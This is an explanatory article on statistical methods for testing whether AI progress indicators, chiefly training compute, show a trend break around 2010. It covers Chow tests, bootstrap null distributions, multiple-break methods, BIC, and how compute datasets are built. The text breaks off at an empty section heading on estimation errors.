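# Statistical evidence for a trend break in AI progress indicators around 2010

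## What a trend break is and which AI indicators are tested for one

According to many histories of artificial intelligence (AI), the field entered a new phase between 2010 and 2012, when a family of methods called deep learning displaced older ones. Statistically, this is a claim of a trend break, or structural break, which is a date when the parameters that describe a series, such as its growth rate, change. The best-known version concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months afterwards. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that OpenAI extended in 2019, places the change in 2012. Writers make similar claims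 about investment, publications, conference attendance and test scores, often without saying whether they mean the same date or the same kind of change.

### What happened between 2009 and 2012

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In training, a program feeds it examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's pioneers, say its key aspect is that a general-purpose procedure learns from the data which features of an image or a sound matter. Engineers used to design those features by hand. They recall that most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. Interest returned around 2006, when a group convened by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a way to set a deep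 network's initial weights one layer at a time.

Faster hardware then made the idea practical. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations in parallel, let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster, and speech recognition was the first major application. At a 2009 workshop of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, researchers presented a speech network with up to eight hidden layers (layers between input and output). It set a record on a small standard test, but Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, who took part in the research, write in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that it was only slightly better than the best earlier single system. They also write that training was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run enough experiments to learn which parts of the method mattered.

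The large gain came in 2011, when Microsoft researchers, building on work with the University of Toronto, cut the error rate on an industry speech recognition benchmark to about 16%, according to Communications of the ACM. The rate had been stuck at 24% for more than a decade. By 2012 many of the major speech groups were developing versions of the 2009 network, and Android phones already ran some of them. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint overview by four of these groups, reports that deep networks beat the older statistical method on a variety of benchmarks, sometimes by a large margin.

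Computer vision followed in September 2012, when the network AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition for classifying photographs and almost halved the error rate. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe training its 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled images, using two GPUs for five to six days. In a later prologue to the paper, they blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on a shortage of labelled data and computation, since the training algorithm was already available.

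Sevilla and colleagues prefer to start the deep learning era in 2010 instead of with AlexNet, the usual starting point in popular accounts, because most of what made AlexNet notable had appeared earlier. Researchers had trained convolutional networks (the type AlexNet belongs to) on GPUs by 2006. A GPU-trained network from 2009 had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet. By 2010, one team had built networks with nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and another had beaten all competitors on a language task.

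That argument rests on the history of the field, not on the compute series, so Sevilla and colleagues assumed their break date rather than estimating it. They also tried 2012 and found that the growth rates barely changed. This suggests the rates don't depend much on the date, but it doesn't show which date is right. OpenAI's 2012 break date has a different weakness. Its first dataset began with AlexNet, and OpenAI added the older results a year later, so the break date coincides with the boundary between two rounds of data collection.

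### Growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage curves upward on an ordinary chart, and it seems to take off near the right-hand edge whatever year the chart ends. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion. Equal vertical steps on it stand for equal multiplications, so constant percentage growth appears as a straight line:

log₁₀ *y*(*t*) = *a* + *g* · *t*

Here *y* is the quantity, *t* is time in years and *g* is the slope in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Fitting such a line to the logarithm of a series is called a log-linear fit. It yields a growth rate that authors report in any of three ways: as a slope *g*, as a growth factor *F* per year, or as a doubling time *D*, usually in months. The conversions are:

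*F* = 2^(12/*D*)  and  *g* = log₁₀ *F* ≈ 3.61/*D*

A series with a doubling time of 21.3 months doubles 12/21.3 = 0.563 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^0.563 = 1.48 a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOMs). With a doubling time of 5.6 months, it doubles 2.14 times a year and grows by a factor of about 4.4, or 0.65 OOMs. Over ten years, the slower rate gives growth of about 1.7 OOMs and the faster rate about 6.5 OOMs.

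| Doubling time | Growth in a year | OOMs a year | Growth in ten years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 32× | Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years |
| 21.3 months | 1.5× | 0.17 | 50× | Sevilla and colleagues, training compute before 2010 |
| 5.6 months | 4.4× | 0.65 | 2.8 million× | Sevilla and colleagues, training compute from 2010 |
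| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 42 billion× | OpenAI, training compute from 2012 |

Rounding can obscure differences between published growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope before 2010 of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which, rounded to one decimal place, covers doubling times from about 14 to 24 months. Small differences between short doubling times also compound quickly. Over a decade, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 15,000 times as much as one that doubles every 5.6 months.

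### Four patterns that look alike on a chart

An upward bend around 2010 can come from a slope break, a level break, a smooth acceleration or a change in what the series counts. Two extra terms in the equation of the straight line express the breaks, with *T* as the break date:

log₁₀ *y*(*t*) = *a* + *g* · *t* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *T*) + *d* · [*t* ≥ *T*]

The bracket equals 1 from the break date on and 0 before it. In a slope break, *c* is non-zero and the growth rate changes from *g* to *g* + *c*. In a level break, *d* is non-zero and the series jumps once, though its growth rate may stay the same. A series with a slope break and no jump is a kinked exponential. Sevilla and colleagues describe training compute this way, and they saw no noticeable discontinuity around 2010.

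The speech error rate looks more like a level break, with a long plateau followed by a drop of a third within a year. Determining whether the pace of improvement also changed would require several years of scores from after the drop.

The two kinds of break are easy to confuse because a jump inside the fitting window changes the slope of the fitted line. If observations are evenly spread over a window of *L* years and a jump of *d* OOMs falls in the middle, the log-linear fit overstates the annual slope by 1.5 × *d*/*L*. A single tenfold jump in the middle of a ten-year window adds 0.15 OOMs a year, as much as Moore's law, even if growth is the same before and after the jump. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that a related effect influenced OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time, because it mixed a new group of very large models, far above the older trend, with ordinary ones.

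Smooth acceleration has no break date. In hyperbolic growth, for example, the percentage growth rate rises steadily as the series grows. An analyst who cuts such a series in two will always find faster growth after the cut than before it. The simplest case is a curve whose logarithm is quadratic, *a* + *b* · *t* + *k* · *t*², with *t* measured from the start of the series. If the data are evenly spaced over *E* years and the cut comes after *T* years, a fitted line has slope *b* + *k* · *T* before the cut and *b* + *k* · (*T* + *E*) after it. The difference is *k* · *E*, which does not depend on the cut date, so cutting at 1980 would give the same apparent break as cutting at 2010. Different doubling times on either side of an assumed date are therefore weak evidence for a break at that date, however large the gap. Formal tests look for better evidence, namely that a model with a break fits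 clearly better than a smooth curve and fits worse when the break is moved.

A change in what is counted can produce any of these shapes without any change in AI. OpenAI aimed to estimate compute to within a factor of two or three for the post-2012 models in its chart, but only to within an order of magnitude for the older ones. Selection rules matter too, because researchers cannot record every model and instead collect "notable" ones. The database that Epoch AI, a research institute, now maintains includes models that advanced the state of the art, are heavily cited, are historically important or have more than a million monthly users. Hardly any AI system of the 1970s could have met the last condition.

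Such choices need not distort the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* finds that recent training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year whether the sample is all notable models, the models with the most compute, the top language models or the top models of leading companies. But that agreement covers recent years, so it is little evidence that a comparison between 1975 and 2015 would be unaffected by the choice of sample.

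Which of these patterns holds determines how a forecaster should use the data from before 2010. If there was a true slope break, only the later observations bear on the current growth rate, though the earlier ones show that a rate can persist for half a century before it changes. If growth accelerated smoothly, the old data belong in the fit, and the forecast should grow faster than the post-2010 average because the growth rate is still rising. If the bend came from a change in counting, the forecaster may have no reliable rate from before 2010. A single straight line through the whole record would give a rate between 1.5 and 4.4 times a year, which describes neither period.

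### Inputs, research output and capabilities

The series that researchers examine for a break around 2010 fall into three groups. Input indicators measure the compute, money and people that go into AI. Research output indicators cover publications and, more loosely, conference attendance. Capability indicators measure what systems can do, usually by benchmark scores. A break in one group does not imply a break in another, and even within a group, one series can show a break when another does not.

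AI investment and training compute moved separately for decades. OpenAI noted that people usually describe the history of AI investment as booms and busts, but the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, had only a small effect on training compute. A plausible reason is that compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law before 2012, so a laboratory with a flat budget could get that growth from better chips. The two have moved more closely together since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year and attributes most of the growth to higher spending. The word "compute" also refers to several different data series. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a doubling time of nine months for new computing capacity worldwide, which is a count of chips sold and doesn't directly measure the size of any one training run.

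Research output depends on what researchers and reviewers find interesting as well as on resources. Around the time of AlexNet, as Krizhevsky and colleagues recall, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so provided no insight into how to design a vision system. In a field with such reviewers, publication counts will shift later than results. Conference attendance probably lags further, since people travel to conferences on a subject after it has become exciting.

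Capabilities depend on algorithms and data as well as compute, and better algorithms can greatly reduce the compute needed. OpenAI estimated that one neural machine translation system used 79 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁰ operations). The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models, also dealt with translation, but OpenAI put its compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times less. A chart of compute would therefore understate the transformer's importance.

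Results also differ between capability indicators. In an April 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry looked for a recent acceleration in four metrics and found strong evidence of it in three.

Benchmark scores pose another problem because they have limits. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so it cannot keep improving by a constant number of percentage points, and the choice of scale can create or hide a bend. Many benchmarks are also too recent to show a break around 2010. The ImageNet competition first ran that year, so there is no earlier trend to compare its scores with, and dating a break in image recognition requires an older benchmark or several joined together.

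## How to test a series for a break

An analyst can test a series for a break if it reaches far enough back to have an earlier trend. The steps, in order, are to transform the series, state a model without a break, choose the kind of break to look for, decide whether to take its date from outside the series or search the series for it, compute a statistic, compare the statistic with what chance alone would produce, and report how uncertain the date is. These methods come mostly from econometrics, where analysts work with long, evenly spaced series such as quarterly output. AI data rarely look like that, so several steps need changing.

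### Scale, no-break model and alternative

The analyst starts by taking logarithms of compute, spending and paper counts. Scores with a ceiling need other transformations. The analyst should choose the scale and the rule for which models count before running the test.

The no-break model is a straight line through the logarithms with random scatter around it. The alternative adds a slope break, a level break or both. Adding fewer terms gives the test a better chance of detecting a real break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), a review of the econometric methods, makes this point about models in which only some coefficients change. However, a model with only a slope break makes a jump in level look like faster growth. The comparison also needs to include a smooth curve, because a straight line would fit a smoothly accelerating series poorly too.

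### The Chow test on two short series

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a date known in advance. The analyst fits one line to all *n* points and adds up the squared residuals (the squared vertical distances from the points to the line). Call the total *S*₁. Then the analyst fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared residuals from both, which gives *S*₂. With *k* coefficients in each line (here two, an intercept and a slope), the statistic is:

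*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − 2*k*)]

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. If there is no break, and the scatter is independent, normally distributed and equally large before and after the candidate break date, *F* follows the F distribution with *k* and *n* − 2*k* degrees of freedom.

Suppose an analyst tests two invented series for a break by splitting both after year 4. Each number is the base-10 logarithm of some quantity, such as training compute.

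| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Series B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The fits give these results:

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in years 1–4 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Slope in years 5–8 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| *S*₁, one line | 0.650 | 1.262 |
| *S*₂, two lines | 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004 | 0.200 + 0.367 = 0.567 |
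| *F* | (0.646/2) / (0.004/4) = 323 | (0.695/2) / (0.567/4) = 2.45 |

The slope rises by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in both series. In Series A, growth goes from 1.4 times a year to 4.6 times, close to the rates that Sevilla and colleagues published for training compute before and after 2010. When there is no break, *F* exceeds the critical value only 5% of the time. For 2 and 4 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 6.94, according to the tables in SOWISO's *Formulas, Statistical Tables and R Commands*. *F* is well above this value for Series A and well below it for Series B, where the data scatter too widely around both lines for eight points to establish the change in slope.

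Assuming a kink with no jump slightly strengthens the evidence for a break in B. The model then has three coefficients instead of four, the squared residuals sum to 0.585, and *F* rises to 5.78. This is much closer to the critical value of 6.61 for 1 and 5 degrees of freedom, but still below it.

A significant result doesn't confirm that the break happened at the tested date. In Series A, a split after year 3 gives an *F* of 277 and a split after year 5 gives 13.4, and both exceed the critical value of 6.94. Boldea and Hall's guide for practitioners, *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025), warns that a significant statistic at a date chosen in advance may reflect a change at some other date. So if a Chow test rejects a constant trend at 2012, the break may have come in 2010 or 2014, or growth may have accelerated smoothly with no break at all.

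Known-date tests can also cover several dates at once. For example, the *estat sbknown* command in the statistics package Stata tests jointly whether the coefficients changed at any of the dates the user lists.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

The distribution behind the 6.94 applies when the break date is chosen without looking at the series. If an analyst instead tests twenty dates at the 5% level in a series with no break, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The ordinary p-value for the date with the largest statistic, meaning the probability of a statistic at least that large when there is no break, is therefore too small.

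An analyst who tests the year where a chart seems to bend has already searched the data for a break by eye. Taking 2012 from a history of deep learning doesn't fully avoid this problem, because historians single out AlexNet partly for the growth that followed it. A date proposed before the later observations existed would be more independent of the data.

The remedy is to search openly for the break date and adjust the test for the search. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest, now usually called sup-*F*. For decades nobody had the right critical values for it, until Donald Andrews supplied a general treatment in 1993. His values are far above the ordinary ones. Hansen's 2012 lecture notes, *Structural Breaks*, give a 1% critical value of 26.72 for a test of seven coefficients, against 18.48 in the ordinary chi-squared table.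 For one coefficient, the values are 12.16 and 6.63.

The search has to leave out dates near the ends of the series. Hansen recommends skipping the first and last 15% of the observations. The invented series show why:

| Last year of the early line | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F*, Series A | 10.0 | 277 | 323 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| *F*, Series B | 4.76 | 2.69 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 3.39 |

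In Series B, the two largest *F* values are at the edges, where one segment has only two points. A line fits any two points perfectly, so their scatter adds nothing to *S*₂, which inflates *F*. If every segment must have at least three points, the largest *F* in Series B is only 2.69, at year 3. In Series A, the largest is at year 4, with year 3 close behind because the point for year 4 lies almost on both lines.

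### Simulating the null distribution

Published critical values have limits that matter for AI data. Andrews derived his for regressors whose behaviour stays the same over time, so they don't cover a time trend, which rises throughout. Separate theory covers trends, but all of these results are approximations for long series and can fail badly in short ones.

A Wald test compares two slopes by dividing the squared difference between them by the sum of their squared standard errors. In Series B this gives 0.49²/0.0567 = 4.2, which is above 3.84, the 5% critical value for long series, although neither *F* test found a significant change. In a more realistic example, Hansen tested an equation for forecasting US output on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and found a largest Wald statistic of 27. The published approximation gave a p-value of 0.008, but simulating the distribution gave 0.106, which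 is not significant at the 5% level.

The simulation works as follows:

1. Fit the no-break line to the real series and keep the residuals.
2. Build an artificial series at the same dates by adding randomised residuals to that line. By construction, it has no break.
3. Run the entire search on the artificial series, with the same candidate dates, and record the largest *F*.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest *F* is at least as big as the real one.

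Because every artificial series goes through the same search and has the same short segments, the p-value accounts for both the search and flukes from short segments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) followed this procedure in *TasteVal*, which presents a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments. For each model release date that left at least three models on either side, they fitted separate log-linear lines before and after it and computed the Chow *F* against a single line. The largest *F* set the break date. To judge it, they repeated the scan on 3,000 series resampled from the single line's residuals. The ordinary *F* table would have been a poor guide because a segment of three models has only one point more than a line needs.

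Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap (their term covers simulations of this kind), even where published critical values exist. In one version they describe, the wild bootstrap, the analyst keeps each residual at its own date and multiplies it by a random number, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability. The artificial series are then noisy in the same years as the real one, whereas resampling residuals from the whole series mixes noisy years with quiet ones.

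The two reviews differ over how to measure scatter in a Wald statistic. Boldea and Hall advise computing it from the residuals of the no-break fit, because estimates from short segments are imprecise and produce false alarms. Casini and Perron warn against Lagrange multiplier (LM) tests, a related family that relies entirely on the no-break fit. In one set of simulations, the power of such a test fell towards zero as the break grew, because a large unmodelled break inflates the measured scatter. Simulating the null distribution makes the choice less important, since it controls false alarms for any statistic.

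### More than one break

Growth in AI inputs may have changed more than once, and a test designed to find one break can miss both when there are two. If a series speeds up in 2010 and returns to its old rate in 2018, a single split anywhere leaves a poor fit on at least one side. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for finding several breaks in 1998. The analyst first tests the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of one or more, up to a maximum that is usually five. If that test finds a break, the analyst checks whether adding another break within one of the existing segments improves the fit by more than chance would, and repeats this step until no additional break does.

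Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. Boldea and Hall therefore suggest a 1% significance level for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Casini and Perron warn that the one-more-break sequence sometimes stops too early and that analysts should not apply it mechanically. They recommend using the overall test to decide whether there is any break, then starting the sequence from a number of breaks above zero if necessary.

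Bai and Perron's algorithm finds the best break dates by fitting each possible segment of the series once and then finding the best combination of segments. This takes little computation because a series of 100 points has at most 5,050 distinct segments, even though it has more than 71 million possible sets of five break dates. Each segment must contain a minimum share of the sample, and the usual minimum of 15% allows up to five breaks.

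A shortcut for finding several breaks is to find the best single break, split the series there and search each part. This works for many models because the first search converges on one of the true breaks. Casini and Perron report a 2017 proof that the shortcut fails for breaks in a linear trend, the kind that matters for compute or spending. Analysts of such series should estimate the break dates together.

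### How uncertain is the date?

Testing whether a break exists is a separate problem from estimating when it happened. Eo and Morley (2015) note that much of the literature treats uncertainty about timing only as an obstacle to testing for existence, and that inference about timing needs its own methods.

The break date of a kinked line is where its two segments meet, so an error in the height of one segment moves the date by that error divided by the change in slope. In the growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues found, the slope changes by 0.65 − 0.17 = 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. If all the estimates before 2010 were ten times too low, the kink would appear about two years too early. Errors of that size are plausible for individual old models, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Distinguishing 2010 from 2012 therefore requires good estimates of the level of early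 compute as well as its growth rate.

Confidence intervals for a break date can differ widely between methods. Bai's 1997 method centres the interval on the best-fitting date, and the interval narrows quickly as the break gets larger. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argued in 2007 that such intervals are too narrow for small and moderate breaks, and proposed keeping every date that a separate test cannot rule out. Hansen dated a doubtful break in his output equation to the fourth quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while the Elliott–Müller interval ran from 1981 to 2011 and did not include the estimate. For the variance of output, where the evidence of a break was strong, Bai's interval covered half a year and the Elliott–Müller interval covered 13 years. Hansen advises calculating both. Casini and Perron find that the Elliott–Müller method comes closest to its stated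 coverage but can return the whole sample, even for a large break.

Another method is to resample the data. Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from their benchmark's tasks and runs and re-estimated the break date in each, so their intervals for growth after the break include uncertainty about the date. When they fixed the date, the interval for the doubling time after the break narrowed from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months.

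Overlapping intervals for two break dates do not show that the series broke together. Casini and Perron describe tests whose null hypothesis is that the breaks share a date, so the analyst needs evidence to claim that the dates differ. Such tests suit a claim that, for example, compute and investment changed in the same year.

### Segmented regression, BIC and cross-validation

Analysts of AI data more often compare several fitted shapes than run a sequence of formal tests. They fit a segmented regression, in which straight pieces join at a kink or jump at a break, alongside a single line and a smooth curve, and then ask which shape earns its extra parameters. A common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For least-squares fits to the same data, up to a constant:

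BIC = *n* · ln(*S*/*n*) + *p* · ln(*n*)

Here *S* is the sum of squared residuals and *p* the number of parameters, including the break date if the analyst searched for it. Lower is better. Each extra parameter adds ln(*n*), which is 2.1 for eight points and 5.8 for 333. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of *D* in their scores corresponds roughly to odds of *e*^(*D*/2) in favour of the lower one, so a difference of 2 is weak evidence and a difference of 10 is strong. On the invented series, with the kink at its best whole year, the scores are:

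| Model | Parameters | BIC, Series A | BIC, Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −15.9 | −10.6 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | −33.6 | −13.2 |
| Kinked line, date searched for | 4 | −51.2 | −12.9 |

In Series A the kink scores decisively better than the smooth quadratic curve. In Series B the quadratic and the kink both score somewhat better than the straight line, at odds of three or four to one, but their two scores are almost equal to each other. Series B therefore gives weak evidence that growth sped up, but no information about whether it did so suddenly. The same may be true of many AI series, and a kinked line drawn through the points can easily hide it.

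BIC is a rough tool for detecting breaks. A break date has no meaning if there is no break, so counting it as one parameter in BIC's penalty is a convention. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which Bai and Perron's sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

Epoch AI used several criteria together in its 2024 study of training compute. It fitted a simple exponential, an exponential with a kink, an exponential with a jump, and a hyperbolic curve. For the models with a break, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC, excluding dates that left fewer than ten points in a segment. It also ran a tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and predicts each part from a model fitted to the other nine. The average squared error of these predictions shows whether a model's extra flexibility helps it predict points that were not used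 in the fit. When the parts are chosen at random, though, most of the predicted points lie between earlier and later points that were used in the fit. The check therefore measures how well a model fills gaps in the data rather than how well it extends beyond them, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

Finally, Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the AI models in the dataset. This gives intervals for the slopes and break dates, and the share of samples in which a fit with a break had the lower BIC. That share measures how stable the ranking is, not the probability that a break occurred. Each sample omits about 37% of the AI models and repeats others, and the repeated points make a flexible fit look better than it would on fresh data.

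No method is best for every series. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser et al., 2026) presents a package that runs ten detection algorithms and counts how many find a break near the same date. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods suit the data. CUSUM, one of the ten, is designed to detect shifts in the average of a series without a trend, but logged compute has a strong trend. The package also uses a language model to suggest a historical event for each break date. So much happens in AI that some event falls close to almost any date, so a plausible match adds little evidence.

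### Why AI series are harder than economic ones

Statistics offices publish economic output every quarter, but AI models appear irregularly, with several in some weeks and none for years in the early record. A regression on release dates can handle the gaps, but it gives each model equal weight, so recent years, which have many more models, dominate the fit. Averaging by year gives each year equal weight, even if only one model is on record for that year. Standard corrections for correlated errors compare each observation with the one before it, so they treat a gap of one week like a gap of four years.

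Having few early data points limits which breaks an analyst can find. Epoch AI's 2024 database had 333 compute estimates for notable models from 2010 to May 2024. Under a rule that excludes the first 15% of observations, 2010 would be a candidate date only if the database also held at least 59 models from before that year. A minimum of ten points per segment is easier to meet, but one or two unusual models can then change the slope of the early trend line. Adding recent models makes the 15% rule harder to meet, because a smaller share of the sample then predates 2010.

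The scatter also differs between periods, because old compute estimates are less accurate and recent samples mix very large models with small ones. The Chow test assumes equal scatter, and Casini and Perron report that a change in variance at some other date can severely distort tests for a change in coefficients. In Hansen's output data, for example, the equation showed no reliable break once he simulated the null distribution, but the variance of its errors clearly fell, from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 after. An analyst can check for a change in variance by running the same search on the squared residuals. If the variance changed, a Wald test with separate variances for each period, together with a wild bootstrap, is safer than the ordinary *F*.

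Record series are also harder to test because their points are not independent, whether they track the largest model so far, the best score so far or the top ten at release. One exceptional model raises the threshold for later entries, so the residuals stay high or low for long stretches, which looks like a bend. Casini and Perron note that tests can reject the no-break model too often when errors are strongly correlated. In the extreme case, the series is a random walk, in which every shock shifts the level permanently and the series can drift far from a straight line without a change in its average growth. An analyst can then test the changes between successive observations instead of the levels, or use one of the procedures that Casini and Perron describe as valid whether or not the series is a random walk.

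A record also depends on how many models the dataset covers. Suppose the logged compute of models in a given year is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest of two models is on average 0.56 orders of magnitude above the mean, and the largest of twenty is 1.87 above it. If coverage rose from two models a year to twenty around 2010, the yearly maximum would jump about twentyfold even if laboratories had changed nothing. To separate this effect from real growth, an analyst can repeatedly draw the same number of models from each year at random, rebuild the record series and rerun the whole search.

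## How the training compute record is built

Developers often publish a model without stating how much computation its training took, so researchers have to reconstruct much of the training compute series. They choose which models to include, estimate each one's compute, and sometimes revise the estimates years later. Any of these steps can change the slope of the series or move its break date.

### Which models count

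Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models from literature reviews, histories of the field, older datasets and the most cited papers of leading conferences. To qualify, a model generally had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for notability, such as having more than 1,000 citations. New papers have had little time to collect citations, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onward.

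They then removed models with unusually little compute, dropping any model whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within a year and a half of it. This removed five of 123 models, many of them from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. The researchers first picked the outliers by eye, then chose the threshold to match. They kept models with unusually high compute because they wanted to follow the models that push the frontier. Removing only low outliers raises the average, almost entirely in recent years, because before 2010 a three-year window holds about one model, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The effect on growth rates is probably small because so few models were removed.

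Epoch AI has since expanded the dataset to more than 3,700 models. Notability was at first the condition for entry, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* describes it. It is now a label that Epoch AI attaches to 1,128 of 3,731 models, and the criteria have changed too:

| Criterion | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Performance | An important advance on the state of the art | The best model of its time at a task of real interest |
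| History | Historical importance | Historical significance equal to the other criteria |
| Use | Deployment in a notable context | More than a million monthly users |
| Training cost | None | More than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher |
| Judgement | Subjective selection from 2020 onward | Discretion of Epoch AI staff |

The summary beside the database's charts still gives the old threshold of 1,000 citations, so an analyst should filter on the label itself. Epoch AI updates the file daily, according to its *Data on AI Models* (2025), so the analyst should also save a dated copy.

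The cost criterion complicates a test for a trend break because training cost is closely tied to training compute, the quantity being tested. At the end of 2009, the trend line of Sevilla and colleagues stood at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which AlexNet's two GPUs could have performed in a few minutes. No model near that line could have cost a million dollars, so the criterion adds expensive models only to the recent record. Early models are often included for their influence. Epoch AI notes that many neural network breakthroughs performed worse than rival techniques of their day. Choosing early models for their ideas and recent ones partly for their size will tend to exaggerate an upward bend in the trend. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI also prefers the version with the most compute.

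### Counting operations and timing chips

Researchers estimate compute in two main ways. The first is to count the operations. For each training example, a network computes an answer (the forward pass) and then works back through its layers to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the two together cost three forward passes. Papers often state the cost of a forward pass in multiply-adds, each of which is two operations. The total is:

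compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. For AlexNet, OpenAI used 0.75 billion multiply-adds, 1.2 million images and 90 epochs, and arrived at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs give 4.9 × 10¹⁷.)

The second way is to time the chips:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

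Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, given delays in memory and between chips. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. Using 5.5 days of training and 33% utilisation, OpenAI estimated a total of 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The 7% gap between the two figures is smaller than the method deserves. OpenAI based the 33% on its own experience, and a utilisation of 50%, which it assumed for one speech system, would have raised the second figure to 0.0087. For other models the two methods differ more, though never by more than a factor of 1.5 where OpenAI published both. Epoch AI's current list allows a further comparison:

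| Model | OpenAI, counting operations | OpenAI, timing chips | Epoch AI's current list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images, 2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seq2Seq (translation, 2014) | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| VGG (images, 2014) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1–1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| Google's translation system (2016) | none | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |

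The compute estimate in the last row is partly a guess. Google's paper gave the hardware for a smaller run than the one that trained its production system. The production run used 100 to 1,000 times more data but one epoch instead of ten, which implies roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied its estimate for the smaller run by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32. The finding that the production system needed nearly 900 times as much compute as the first transformer depends on that multiplier, which could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

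Epoch AI prefers counting operations when a paper gives enough detail, because estimating compute from training time requires assuming a utilisation rate, typically 30–50% for large runs. It also requires knowing the number format, since chips run faster on less precise numbers. For one medical language model whose developers left out such details, the estimate was uncertain by a factor of four.

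Old papers rarely describe the hardware well enough to estimate compute from training time, so counting operations is more useful for them. Some early programs worked with whole numbers, and for these Epoch AI counts integer operations without adjustment. One integer operation from the 1950s therefore counts the same as one low-precision operation on a modern GPU.

For the newest commercial models, both methods can fail because the developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware. Epoch AI sometimes infers their compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of the undisclosed model from its score. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute drives benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each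 entry so that analysts can exclude such estimates.

### How large the errors are

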